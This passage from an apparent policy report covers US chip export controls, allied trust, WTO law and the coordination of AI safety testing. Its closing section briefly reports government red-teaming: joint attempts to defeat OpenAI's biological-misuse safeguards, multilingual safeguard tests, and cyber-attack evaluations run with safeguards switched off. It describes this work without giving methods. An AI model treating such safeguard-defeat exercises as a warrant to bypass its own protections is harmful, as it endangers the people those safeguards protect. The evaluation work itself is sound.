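One relaxation can change a partner's expectations sharply. Imagine that a partner sees an 80 per cent chance that Washington is committed to its controls and a 20 per cent chance that it treats them as something to bargain with. A committed government would relax them in a given year with a probability of 5 per cent, and a bargaining one with a probability of 50 per cent. If Washington then relaxes them, the chance that it is committed becomes:

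(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

After Washington relaxes the controls once, the partner's estimate of the chance of a relaxation in the next year rises from 14 to 37 per cent. If Washington had kept the controls for the year, the estimate would have fallen only to 10 per cent. Under these assumptions, one reversal reduces trust more than a year of consistency increases it.

The reason for relaxing controls matters too. CoCom's members shortened their embargo list together in the 1950s, which gave nobody reason to think a partner was unreliable. Trump justified allowing H200 sales by saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips, but even some senior Republicans were not persuaded. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replied that Huawei's reported progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies. Two senior Democrats asked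 the Commerce Department how allies had reacted, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

Partners also notice whose companies lose sales. In Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained that Washington wanted to block European machines while some American firms sold AI chips to China. His complaint is fair about NVIDIA but less so about American toolmakers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that, unlike ASML and Tokyo Electron, American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories.

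Chatham House called recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and advised middle powers to spread their AI infrastructure across like-minded states. Such hedging is consistent with low trust, but so far partners have not dropped their controls in response. In April 2026, three months after Washington eased its own policy, EU members agreed to control more chips. They gave up little by doing so, since they make few AI chips. The Dutch gave up more by keeping their controls on chipmaking tools, but they have resisted going further.

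### The trade agreements after the tariff ruling

Malaysia and Cambodia made their promises on export controls in return for tariff relief. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the emergency law the president had used did not authorize the tariffs (Popli, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). By the end of July the government had refunded about $100 billion of the $166 billion it had collected from importers (Reuters, *US refunds $128 billion in tariffs struck down by Supreme Court*; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars).

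Trump first imposed a temporary 10 per cent tariff under another law. In July he imposed a further 10 per cent tariff on Malaysia under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which deals with unfair trade practices. The stated reason was forced labour in Malaysia's supply chains, which Malaysia denies. Malaysia's agreement had set a general rate of 19 per cent, with exemptions for semiconductors and more than 1,700 other items. The Supreme Court therefore lowered Malaysia's general rate by more than Malaysia's own concessions had.

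The agreement still helped Malaysia qualify for the 10 per cent US tariff rate because it included a promise to ban imports made with forced labour, according to Malay Mail's *Trump’s new 10pc tariffs on Malaysia* (2026). But Yusof (2026), in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, noted that a separate American investigation into excess industrial capacity could raise the rate.

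In late July, nine months after the signing, the agreement was still unratified. Five opposition members of parliament had challenged it in court, and in June the government asked the court to throw out the case, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026). Malaysia's promise to match American export controls thus remained a political commitment. Its earlier directive on AI chips does not depend on ratification.

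The ruling also removed the 19 per cent tariff on Cambodia. It is unclear whether Cambodia's agreement has entered into force. But the ruling did not affect the United States' earlier decision to lift its arms embargo on the country. A reward already received is safer for a partner than one that depends on a disputed legal power.

### How tightly the termination clauses bind

Critics use the term "poison pills" for the clauses that let Washington end these agreements over a partner's new deals with other countries. The clauses add little legally, because either side may withdraw for any reason. They serve mainly as a warning to the partner of what might make Washington leave. They cover only such deals, so a failure to enforce chip controls would not trigger them.

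Chen (2025) notes in *A Reality Check on the Importance of Poison Pill Clauses* that older American trade agreements with Singapore, Australia and South Korea also had security exceptions and allowed withdrawal at six months' notice, but that governments treated these as formalities. The 2018 agreement with Mexico and Canada went further and let a member leave if another made a trade agreement with a "non-market country", which in practice meant China. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Beyond Tariffs* describes the newer clauses as harsher because they restrain only Malaysia and Cambodia and rely on vague ideas of American interests or security instead of a defined type of country.

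A study in the Journal of World Trade, *US Poison Pills and the Limits of Dual Engagement*, concludes that the US poison pill clauses may constrain partners less than their wording suggests. Their force depends on how much a country exports to the United States, what other markets it has and how it expects Washington to treat it after termination.

For example, suppose that a country would gain 4 from a new agreement with China and lose 10 if its American agreement were terminated. If the chance of termination is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 3, so the country gains by signing with China. At 50 per cent the expected loss is 5, so it should not sign. But if it expects the same American tariffs with or without the American agreement, it would lose almost nothing from termination, and the clause would hardly deter it.

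The Supreme Court's ruling weakened the Malaysian clause, which threatens a return to the tariff announced in April 2025, because the president can no longer impose that tariff under the emergency law. Washington could use another law, as it did in July, though each alternative has its own conditions.

Evidence of how partners behave is limited. Within a week of signing agreements with Washington, Malaysia and Cambodia agreed to an upgraded trade agreement between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. This was a weak test of Malaysia's agreement with Washington, since its clause refers to new bilateral agreements and the upgrade was regional. Indonesia was meanwhile resisting American pressure to accept a similar clause.

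Chen reports that some experts think Malaysia and Cambodia signed to gain time and expected the deals to collapse. If the experts are right, the signatures show how much the two governments feared American tariffs, but not that they trusted American promises.

### Making allies match

Congress is now trying to make American policy harder to reverse and to force allies to follow it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The MATCH Act is aimed at allies.

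As introduced, the MATCH Act would ban sales of immersion lithography machines anywhere in China and restrict five Chinese chip companies by name (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*). The Senate version gives diplomats 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If they fail and further delay would harm national security, Washington must act alone. Negotiators have since replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that toolmakers get American permission.

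The MATCH Act should make Washington more trustworthy in one respect. ChinaTalk notes that no future president could relax the Act's tool controls alone, because they would be in a statute. That would lower the yearly chance, in the table at the start, that Washington drops its control. But Washington could still license AI chips like the H200 for sale to China case by case, which leaves the Dutch complaint about unequal treatment largely unanswered.

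amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a political newsletter, argues that the bill would weaken the president as a negotiator. Current law tells him to seek matching controls from allies "to the extent possible", so he can accept a partial match in return for something else of value. The cost of this freedom is that partners cannot rely on a policy that one person can trade away. Congress would have to choose between flexibility and credibility, and the bill mostly chooses credibility.

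Allies have reacted mainly to the threat. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Four days later, ministers from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but also offered closer coordination, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply ASML.

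The White House told European officials that the bill was Congress's initiative, not its own, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which draws on Politico. This is unlikely to have reassured them, because if a president cannot promise that Congress will leave a deal alone, a partner has to satisfy both the president and Congress.

Japan's government appears to have said much less in public, although the bill would also affect Tokyo Electron and Nikon. It may still oppose the bill. When Washington considered extending its rules to more foreign-made tools in July 2024, Tokyo Electron's shares fell by nearly 7.5 per cent. Japan and the Netherlands objected and won exemptions for their companies, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese vendor of export compliance software.

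### What pressure has won and what it costs

American pressure has often led the Dutch to adopt export controls. During Trump's first term, Washington objected to the sale of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to a Chinese customer and showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and the machine never shipped.

After the United States restricted two older ASML models because they contained American parts, ASML struggled to get licences from both the US and Dutch governments. When the Dutch took over the licensing, they copied the American wording on lithography, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

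| American pressure | Allied response |
|---|---|
| Objection to an extreme ultraviolet sale, Trump's first term | The Dutch let the licence lapse |
| Lobbying after the controls of October 2022 | Japan and the Netherlands controlled more equipment in 2023 |
| Unilateral limits on two ASML models, October 2023 | The Netherlands took over licensing in September 2024 |
| Wider tool controls, December 2024 | The Netherlands controlled inspection equipment from April 2025 |

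Pressure may be only part of the explanation. The Dutch minister responsible for the 2024 change said that technical progress had increased the security risks of exporting the two models. Matching the American rule also let the Dutch decide on licences themselves, so complying restored some of their sovereignty. The MATCH Act offers a similar bargain. But the Dutch and the Japanese did not agree in any earlier round to stop servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, which is what Congress now wants most.

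ASML's finance chief estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That is €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion a year, based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. The softened text should reduce the loss if Washington grants some licences. Under a full ban, Chinese chipmakers' output of usable chips would also begin to fall within 12 to 18 months for lack of maintenance.

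Controls also encourage China to replace foreign chipmaking tools. The research firm Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's spending on these tools has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. China was already seeking self-sufficiency, so controls explain only some of that growth. But as the share grows, allied controls can achieve less, whether or not allies adopt them willingly.

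The political damage is harder to measure. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands had many ways to delay cooperation if Washington alienated them, and that at worst they might relax existing controls. Neither has relaxed its controls. Resentment might instead lead to slower inspections or more generous licensing, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

### When the leading member defects

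Multilateral institutions might not have held Washington to its policy either. Under CoCom's rules, selling H200s to China would have required every member's consent, so the Dutch could have blocked the sale or agreed to it in return for permission to sell more lithography machines. But Washington could have declared a national interest and gone ahead anyway. The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves such decisions to each government. A stronger institution could have forced Washington to explain the sale in advance, but a determined president could still have approved it.

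An institution can, however, keep its own rules in place when the leading country relaxes its controls. European exporters still need a licence to send an H100 or H200 to China, whatever the United States decides. This does little to keep AI chips out of China, since a Chinese company with an American licence can buy them directly from NVIDIA. The United States does not dominate the supply of chipmaking tools in the same way. If the Dutch relaxed their controls, China could buy lithography machines that no American company makes, so the United States has a practical reason to care whether the Dutch government still trusts it.

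## What the weakening of the World Trade Organization changes

A government that no longer trusts a partner's promises on chip controls has no court to enforce them. The WTO, which has 166 members, had a court for trade disputes until 2019. Some people conclude from the WTO's decline that bilateral deals are the only way left for governments to coordinate. Others reply that the WTO never harmonised export controls, so its decline matters mainly for technical standards and for the limits it placed on coercive deals.

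### Trade rules that apply to export controls

The WTO's main rules on goods come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which took effect in 1948. *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986) contains several articles relevant to chips.

Article I requires most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment. If a member gives an advantage to one country's trade, it must give the same advantage to every other member "immediately and unconditionally". The rule covers exports as well as imports. On a plain reading, the United States must give buyers in every WTO member, including China, the same licence-free access to advanced chips that it gives approved companies in the United Arab Emirates.

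Article XI bans restrictions on exports other than duties, taxes and charges, and it lists export licences among the forbidden methods. Its exceptions cover matters such as food shortages, and none obviously fits AI chips. Under Article XIII, a member that restricts exports to one country must similarly restrict exports to all others.

On their own, these articles forbid most of what chip controls do. Governments therefore rely on the security exception in Article XXI, which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

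### How panels have read the security exception

For decades governments disagreed about who decides whether the exception applies. A WTO panel, which hears a dispute first, ruled on this for the first time in 2019. Ukraine had complained that since January 2016 Russia had stopped Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan from crossing their shared border. According to the panel's report (WTO, 2019), Russia barely defended the restrictions themselves and argued that the panel should do no more than record that Russia had invoked Article XXI.

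The panel rejected that argument but still ruled in Russia's favour. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note in the American Journal of International Law, explains the reasoning. The panel itself decides whether a war or emergency exists. An emergency can be an active or latent armed conflict, a crisis or heightened tension, or general instability in or around a state, but ordinary political and economic differences are not enough. The member then decides what its essential security interests are and how to protect them, as long as it acts in good faith. The panel will object only if the measures are so unrelated to the emergency that the security explanation is implausible.

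Russia passed this test easily because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. A 2019 article from the Canadian Bar Association predicted that the United States would have trouble defending its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs in this way. In December 2022, panels ruled against those tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, finding that the United States had not imposed them in time of war or other emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed.

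Chip controls would be easier to defend than the metals tariffs. The United States could invoke the clause on supplying a military establishment, since it has justified the controls from the start by citing military uses of AI. The case note warns that armed forces need so many goods that a broad reading of this clause would create a major loophole. But Washington has weakened this defence by approving chip sales to firms that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. A panel might still accept that limiting the number of chips protects American security, because the good-faith test is lenient.

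Washington's partners could find the security exception harder to use, since it covers only a member's own security interests. Suppose Malaysia restricted Chinese servers because its trade agreement with the United States required it to match an American measure. China could argue that the restriction served American security and that Malaysia adopted it to avoid a tariff. The Dutch and Japanese governments reduced this risk by presenting their 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment as national measures. That would be harder to do if they were adopting controls to meet the MATCH Act's deadline.

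### China's complaint against the chip controls

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022, three days after the metals rulings, in a case known as DS615. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists the claims in *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. China cited Articles I and XI of the GATT, its article on publishing and administering trade rules, and parts of the WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property.

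USTR spokesman Adam Hodge replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, according to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its firms' 26 per cent share of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, according to a USTR letter.

A WTO dispute begins with consultations between the two governments. If they fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel after 60 days, so China could have asked for one from February 2023. In January 2026, USTR still listed the case as pending and showed no panel.

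China probably stopped there because it had little to gain from winning. The United States could have appealed, as it did in the metals cases, and nobody would have heard the case. China also justifies some of its own export controls on security grounds, so a ruling that narrowed the security exception might have hurt China later.

### A court of appeal without judges

The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, alleging that the body had exceeded its mandate. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can halt a case indefinitely by appealing. WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told reporters that such a case "goes into the void", according to The Jakarta Post. But she called it a myth that the whole system had stopped working,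 because members still resolve trade concerns through committees, bilateral talks and panels.

Members filed 55 new disputes between the start of the paralysis in 2019 and October 2026, an average of about eight a year. China's complaint of December 2022 was the WTO's 615th dispute in 28 years, an average of about 22 a year. Governments therefore still find the system useful, though less so than before.

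In 2020, some members also set up a substitute court, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants send their appeals to arbitrators and agree to accept the result. Junio (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, counts 61 participating members with roughly 60 per cent of global trade. China, Brazil and the EU take part, but the United States does not.

WTO law now gives America's allies more reason to be cautious about export controls than it gives America. China could take a complaint about Dutch controls on lithography machines to a final ruling, because China and the EU both accept interim appeals. It could not do the same with the American controls that prompted the Dutch ones.

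### Yaoundé and the talks since

WTO members have also struggled to agree on new rules. Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026 and left without a declaration. The immediate cause was a dispute over extending a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streamed films, which members had maintained since 1998. According to the United States, 164 members agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey refused (USTR, *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026). *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (Spisak, 2026) recounts that the United States would not endorse a plan for reform talks without the extension. The moratorium lapsed, and the reform plan also failed.

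Single members blocked two other agreements from becoming part of WTO law:

| Proposal | Support | Who blocked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the duty moratorium to 2030 | 164 of 166 members | Brazil and Turkey | The moratorium lapsed |
| Add an agreement on investment to WTO law | 165 of 166 members | India | The agreement stays outside WTO law |
| Add an agreement on e-commerce to WTO law | 66 participants | India | Participants decided to apply it among themselves |

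The vetoes came from practice as well as size. GATT's original text gave each member one vote and let a majority decide most questions, but members came to rely on consensus instead.

The disagreement over MFN treatment is deeper than the one over the moratorium. Nandi reports in *Ahead of WTO's 14th ministerial meet, USTR pushes rethink in MFN norm* that the United States, in a paper before the conference, asked members to "rethink how the MFN principle functions" and complained that the principle allows free riding. Greer, the US Trade Representative, wanted to discuss making MFN treatment conditional. He also proposed agreements whose benefits would go only to participants. Such agreements would suit a group of chip suppliers that wanted to lower export barriers among themselves.

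Spisak reports that the EU has moved partly in the same direction and now favours clubs of like-minded countries on some subjects. China calls MFN treatment the bedrock of the WTO but is open to flexible agreements among smaller groups. India fears that clubs would let large powers write rules without regard for developing countries. Even Okonjo-Iweala urged members in February 2026 to discuss the MFN principle, according to Business Recorder's *WTO chief urges members to discuss core MFN rule* (2026).

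Talks resumed in Geneva after the summer, and ambassadors led discussions on decision-making, development, fair competition and basic principles such as non-discrimination. McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026) reported that the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, met on 5 and 6 October but made no concrete decisions. The WTO (2026) described a "clear shift" towards more substantive discussion at a session on 23 October. But members were still debating how to organise the talks, and Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) suggested that they were "treading water" until the politics changed.

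That scepticism seems justified. On 30 November Okonjo-Iweala said that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is not until 2028. In a modest sign of movement, India has circulated a paper on safeguards for agreements among smaller groups, which suggests that it might accept some such agreements.

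Existing rules have held up better than the negotiations. A WTO monitoring report estimates that about 72 per cent of world trade in goods still takes place at MFN tariff rates, down from about 80 per cent before President Trump raised tariffs in 2025, according to RTÉ. Some of the remaining trade is also lawful, because GATT lets members of a free-trade area charge each other lower tariffs. But the 72 per cent figure does not measure the effect of export controls. A shipment of chips can count towards it even if the exporter waited months for a licence that a foreign competitor did not need.

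### Are bilateral deals the only option left?

Greer and others who favour bilateral deals are right that the WTO cannot currently make new rules on AI. If 165 of 166 members could not add an agreement on investment, they are unlikely to add one on AI chips, where the United States and China want opposite things.

They could also make the stronger point that MFN treatment hinders the use of tariff cuts to reward cooperation. In the earlier issue-linkage example, a partner accepted chip controls that cost it 5 and were worth 8 to the United States. In return, it got a tariff cut that was worth 7 to it and cost the United States 2. Now suppose that five countries, including the partner, sell the United States equal amounts of the same goods. Under MFN treatment, all five would get the cut. It would cost the United States 10, and the partner would gain less from it, say 4, because its rivals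 would benefit too.

| | Cut for the partner alone | Cut for all five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's net gain | 7 − 5 = 2 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| United States' net gain | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 10 = −2 |

Both governments would reject the deal if the most-favored-nation (MFN) rule made them extend its terms to every WTO member. They could lawfully avoid the rule by forming a free-trade area, but GATT requires the members of such an area to remove duties on substantially all trade between them. The 2025 agreement between the United States and Malaysia, which kept a general American tariff, does not come close to meeting that requirement. Deals of this kind are therefore easier to make when nobody can enforce the MFN rule.

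Governments can still agree on trade rules among themselves when other WTO members object. After India's veto, the 66 participants in the e-commerce agreement, including China and the EU, decided to apply it without the other members' consent. They account for about 70 per cent of global trade. The agreement covers electronic payments, consumer protection and data protection, and participants promise not to charge duties on one another's electronic transmissions. It had 67 participants by October, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

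The agreement needs 45 ratifications to enter into force, and the United States disputes the Director-General's authority to act as its depositary, the official who keeps the text and records who has joined. But the agreement shows that rivals can still write common rules in a large group when they want similar things. Even the United States responded to the failure in Yaoundé by inviting all its trading partners to join a plurilateral moratorium on e-commerce duties, rather than proposing a separate deal with each.

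The argument for bilateral deals also omits the US role in the WTO's decline. The United States disabled the Appellate Body and set the selective tariffs that it then bargained over. Its preference for bilateral deals helped cause the decline, which is therefore weak evidence that governments had no alternative.

### What the WTO did for export controls

The WTO never harmonised export controls. GATT has no list of sensitive goods and no procedure for agreeing on one, and its basic rule is that members should not restrict exports. Western governments built CoCom outside it. Czechoslovakia was an original party to GATT and soon became a target of CoCom's embargo, so the two systems conflicted from the beginning.

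A stronger WTO might have made chip controls harder to coordinate. A coalition of suppliers discriminates against the excluded buyer by design, which Articles I and XIII forbid. With a working Appellate Body, China would have had more reason to pursue DS615, and each ally considering new controls would have had to weigh the risk of losing a similar case.

The WTO has limited export restrictions, sometimes to the benefit of chipmakers. In 2014 the Appellate Body ruled against Chinese restrictions on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum after complaints by the United States, the EU and Japan. China abolished its export quotas the following year. It has since introduced new controls on rare earths, citing national security. The EU could still seek a final ruling on them through interim appeals, although the security exception would make the case harder to win than the one in 2014.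 The United States has given up that option. It is freer to restrict chip exports than it was in 2014, but China is also freer to restrict exports of the minerals used to make chips.

### Limits on coercive deals

The WTO's rules should also protect smaller countries from the kind of pressure Malaysia and Cambodia faced. Under Article II of the GATT, members commit to maximum tariff rates on listed goods, and Article I forbids them to single out one country for a higher rate. A government threatened with such a tariff could, in principle, bring a case instead of signing a deal.

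This protection was slow and limited even before the decline. The metals panels ruled more than four years after Washington imposed the tariffs. If the losing country still does not comply, the winner's final remedy is permission to raise its own trade barriers in return, which would let Malaysia do little damage to the American economy. The US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs within eleven months, probably giving Malaysia faster relief than the WTO would have, though other tariffs soon replaced them.

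Losing WTO protection still weakens a country's bargaining position. A country that expects to eventually win a case can hold out for better terms, and several countries can bring cases together. If a stronger government can ignore the ruling, the weaker one must rely on its own bargaining power. A promise on export controls obtained by threat may not last, since the partner has reason to abandon it as soon as the threat weakens.

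### Technical standards

The most useful part of WTO law for AI safety is probably the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. It covers mandatory product requirements and the tests that show whether a product meets them. A requirement must not restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as safety or national security. If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, members must base their requirements on it unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. If a government follows the standard for a legitimate purpose, its rule is presumed lawful until another member shows that it creates an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

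The agreement therefore makes voluntary standards partly compulsory. If an international standards body publishes a safety test for factory robot software, no country has to regulate these robots, but one that does must base its rules on the test or have a good reason not to. The agreement also requires members to accept each other's test results whenever possible, provided they trust the laboratories. A manufacturer selling in 50 countries might then need to test its robot once instead of 50 times.

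The agreement could also help with chips. If one country required AI chips to report their location and another banned the sale of chips that did, no manufacturer could sell the same chip in both. Each government could ask the other to justify its rule, and an international standard on what the chips may reveal, and to whom, might satisfy both. Either could still claim that its security required an exception.

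Much of this work continues without the Appellate Body. A government that plans a product rule with a significant effect on trade must notify the other members if no international standard exists or if its rule departs from one. Except in urgent cases, it must do so early enough to take their comments into account. Ministers in Yaoundé approved a decision on how the agreement treats developing countries. Further work may give those countries longer to comment, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*.

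The weakening of the WTO has mainly affected enforcement. Unless both sides accept interim appeals, a government that ignores a standard and loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. This matters most for disputes with the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based.

A more basic problem is that the agreement applies only to products. It covers a robot or a chip, but probably not a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers for customers abroad, because that is more like a service. The legal status of a model that customers download is less clear. The WTO has a separate agreement on services, but it places a weaker duty on members to use international standards. Restoring the Appellate Body would not change that, and a new rule for AI services would need the consent of all 166 members.

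## How safety standards have been coordinated

New WTO rules for AI services are unlikely, so governments have coordinated AI safety standards elsewhere. Britain and the United States have run the most detailed joint tests, and a network of ten members has worked to make tests comparable. The EU has adopted legal duties that a regulator can enforce. Bodies with wider membership have mostly produced voluntary standards and reports.

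### British and American joint tests

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum, which the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, test at least one publicly accessible model together and explore staff exchanges. They would share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

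The memorandum did not legally require any of this, but the institutes soon went beyond it. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, describes the work in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each institute ran its own tests of the models' skills in hacking, biology and software development, and for Claude they also tested the safeguards against misuse. They gave the developers their findings before release.

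The hacking results show how much two competent testers can differ. The American institute used 40 public challenges. The British institute used 47, 32 of them private, and published the scores for "apprentice"-level tasks. The figures in brackets are for the best of the older models the institutes tested for comparison.

| New model | American test | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (35%) | 36% (29%) |
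| OpenAI o1 | 45% (35%) | 36% (46%) |

Both times, one institute ranked the new model above the best older one and the other ranked it below. In the American tests, Claude and the best older model were separated by a single challenge, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The gaps for o1 are harder to attribute to error. The choice of tasks is one likely cause, since o1 solved three cryptography challenges in the American set that no other model could.

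The institutes compared o1 with the same four models they had tested a month earlier. Between the two rounds, the best score among those four on the British hacking tasks rose from 36 to 46 per cent, and the best score on the American tasks for improving machine-learning programs fell from 57 to 49 per cent. If the institutes ran all four models each time, chance or changes in method moved the results by eight to ten points. A law that restricted any model scoring above 40 per cent on the British tasks would have restricted none of the four in the first round and at least one in the second.

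Neither institute could force a developer to take part or to delay a release. The tests still had some effect, since OpenAI later said its work with the two institutes had led to practical security improvements, including some from joint attempts to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the partnership favourably, but a developer that gets free expert testing also has good reason to fix what the testers find.

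By 2026 the institutes could publish a single set of results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after China's Moonshot AI released the model. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, but the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

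The other main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do, not what their public versions allow. The institutes did this work without an agreement between governments that included China.

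### How secure the partnership is

The political agreement covering the institutes has been less stable than their work. The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 gave them "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" (White House, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*). The United States suspended the deal three months later. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported that American officials wanted progress in trade talks and were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, described the deal as still only partly revived in late October.

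Issue linkage helps a government win cooperation on chips, but in this case it exposed AI testing to a dispute about food. The institutes still tested Kimi K3 while the deal was in doubt, so the suspension evidently did not end their cooperation.

A more direct threat came in September 2026, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a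 model.

The US government dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain never had a legal right to the models, so its institute depends on the goodwill of American companies and the American government. The American institute is better placed because it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, under which the developers may supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

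### The network of institutes

Coordination among a small group of governments began in November 2024 with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety", as the American institute's new name does, and is more accurate because the network develops ways to measure AI systems and leaves governments to decide how much risk to accept.

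The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first joint exercise tested whether three institutes could run the same test in the same way. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B three public tests, of school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the teams met weekly and recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. They also used two software platforms to learn whether results from one would carry over to the other.

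The second exercise, in early 2025, examined whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers varied with the language and the type of harm. A government therefore cannot assume that English test results hold for citizens who use other languages.

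The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. Because agent testing was so new, the participants concentrated on problems with testing methods instead of comparing models. Britain, Japan and Singapore led both 2025 exercises, and every member except the United States took part.

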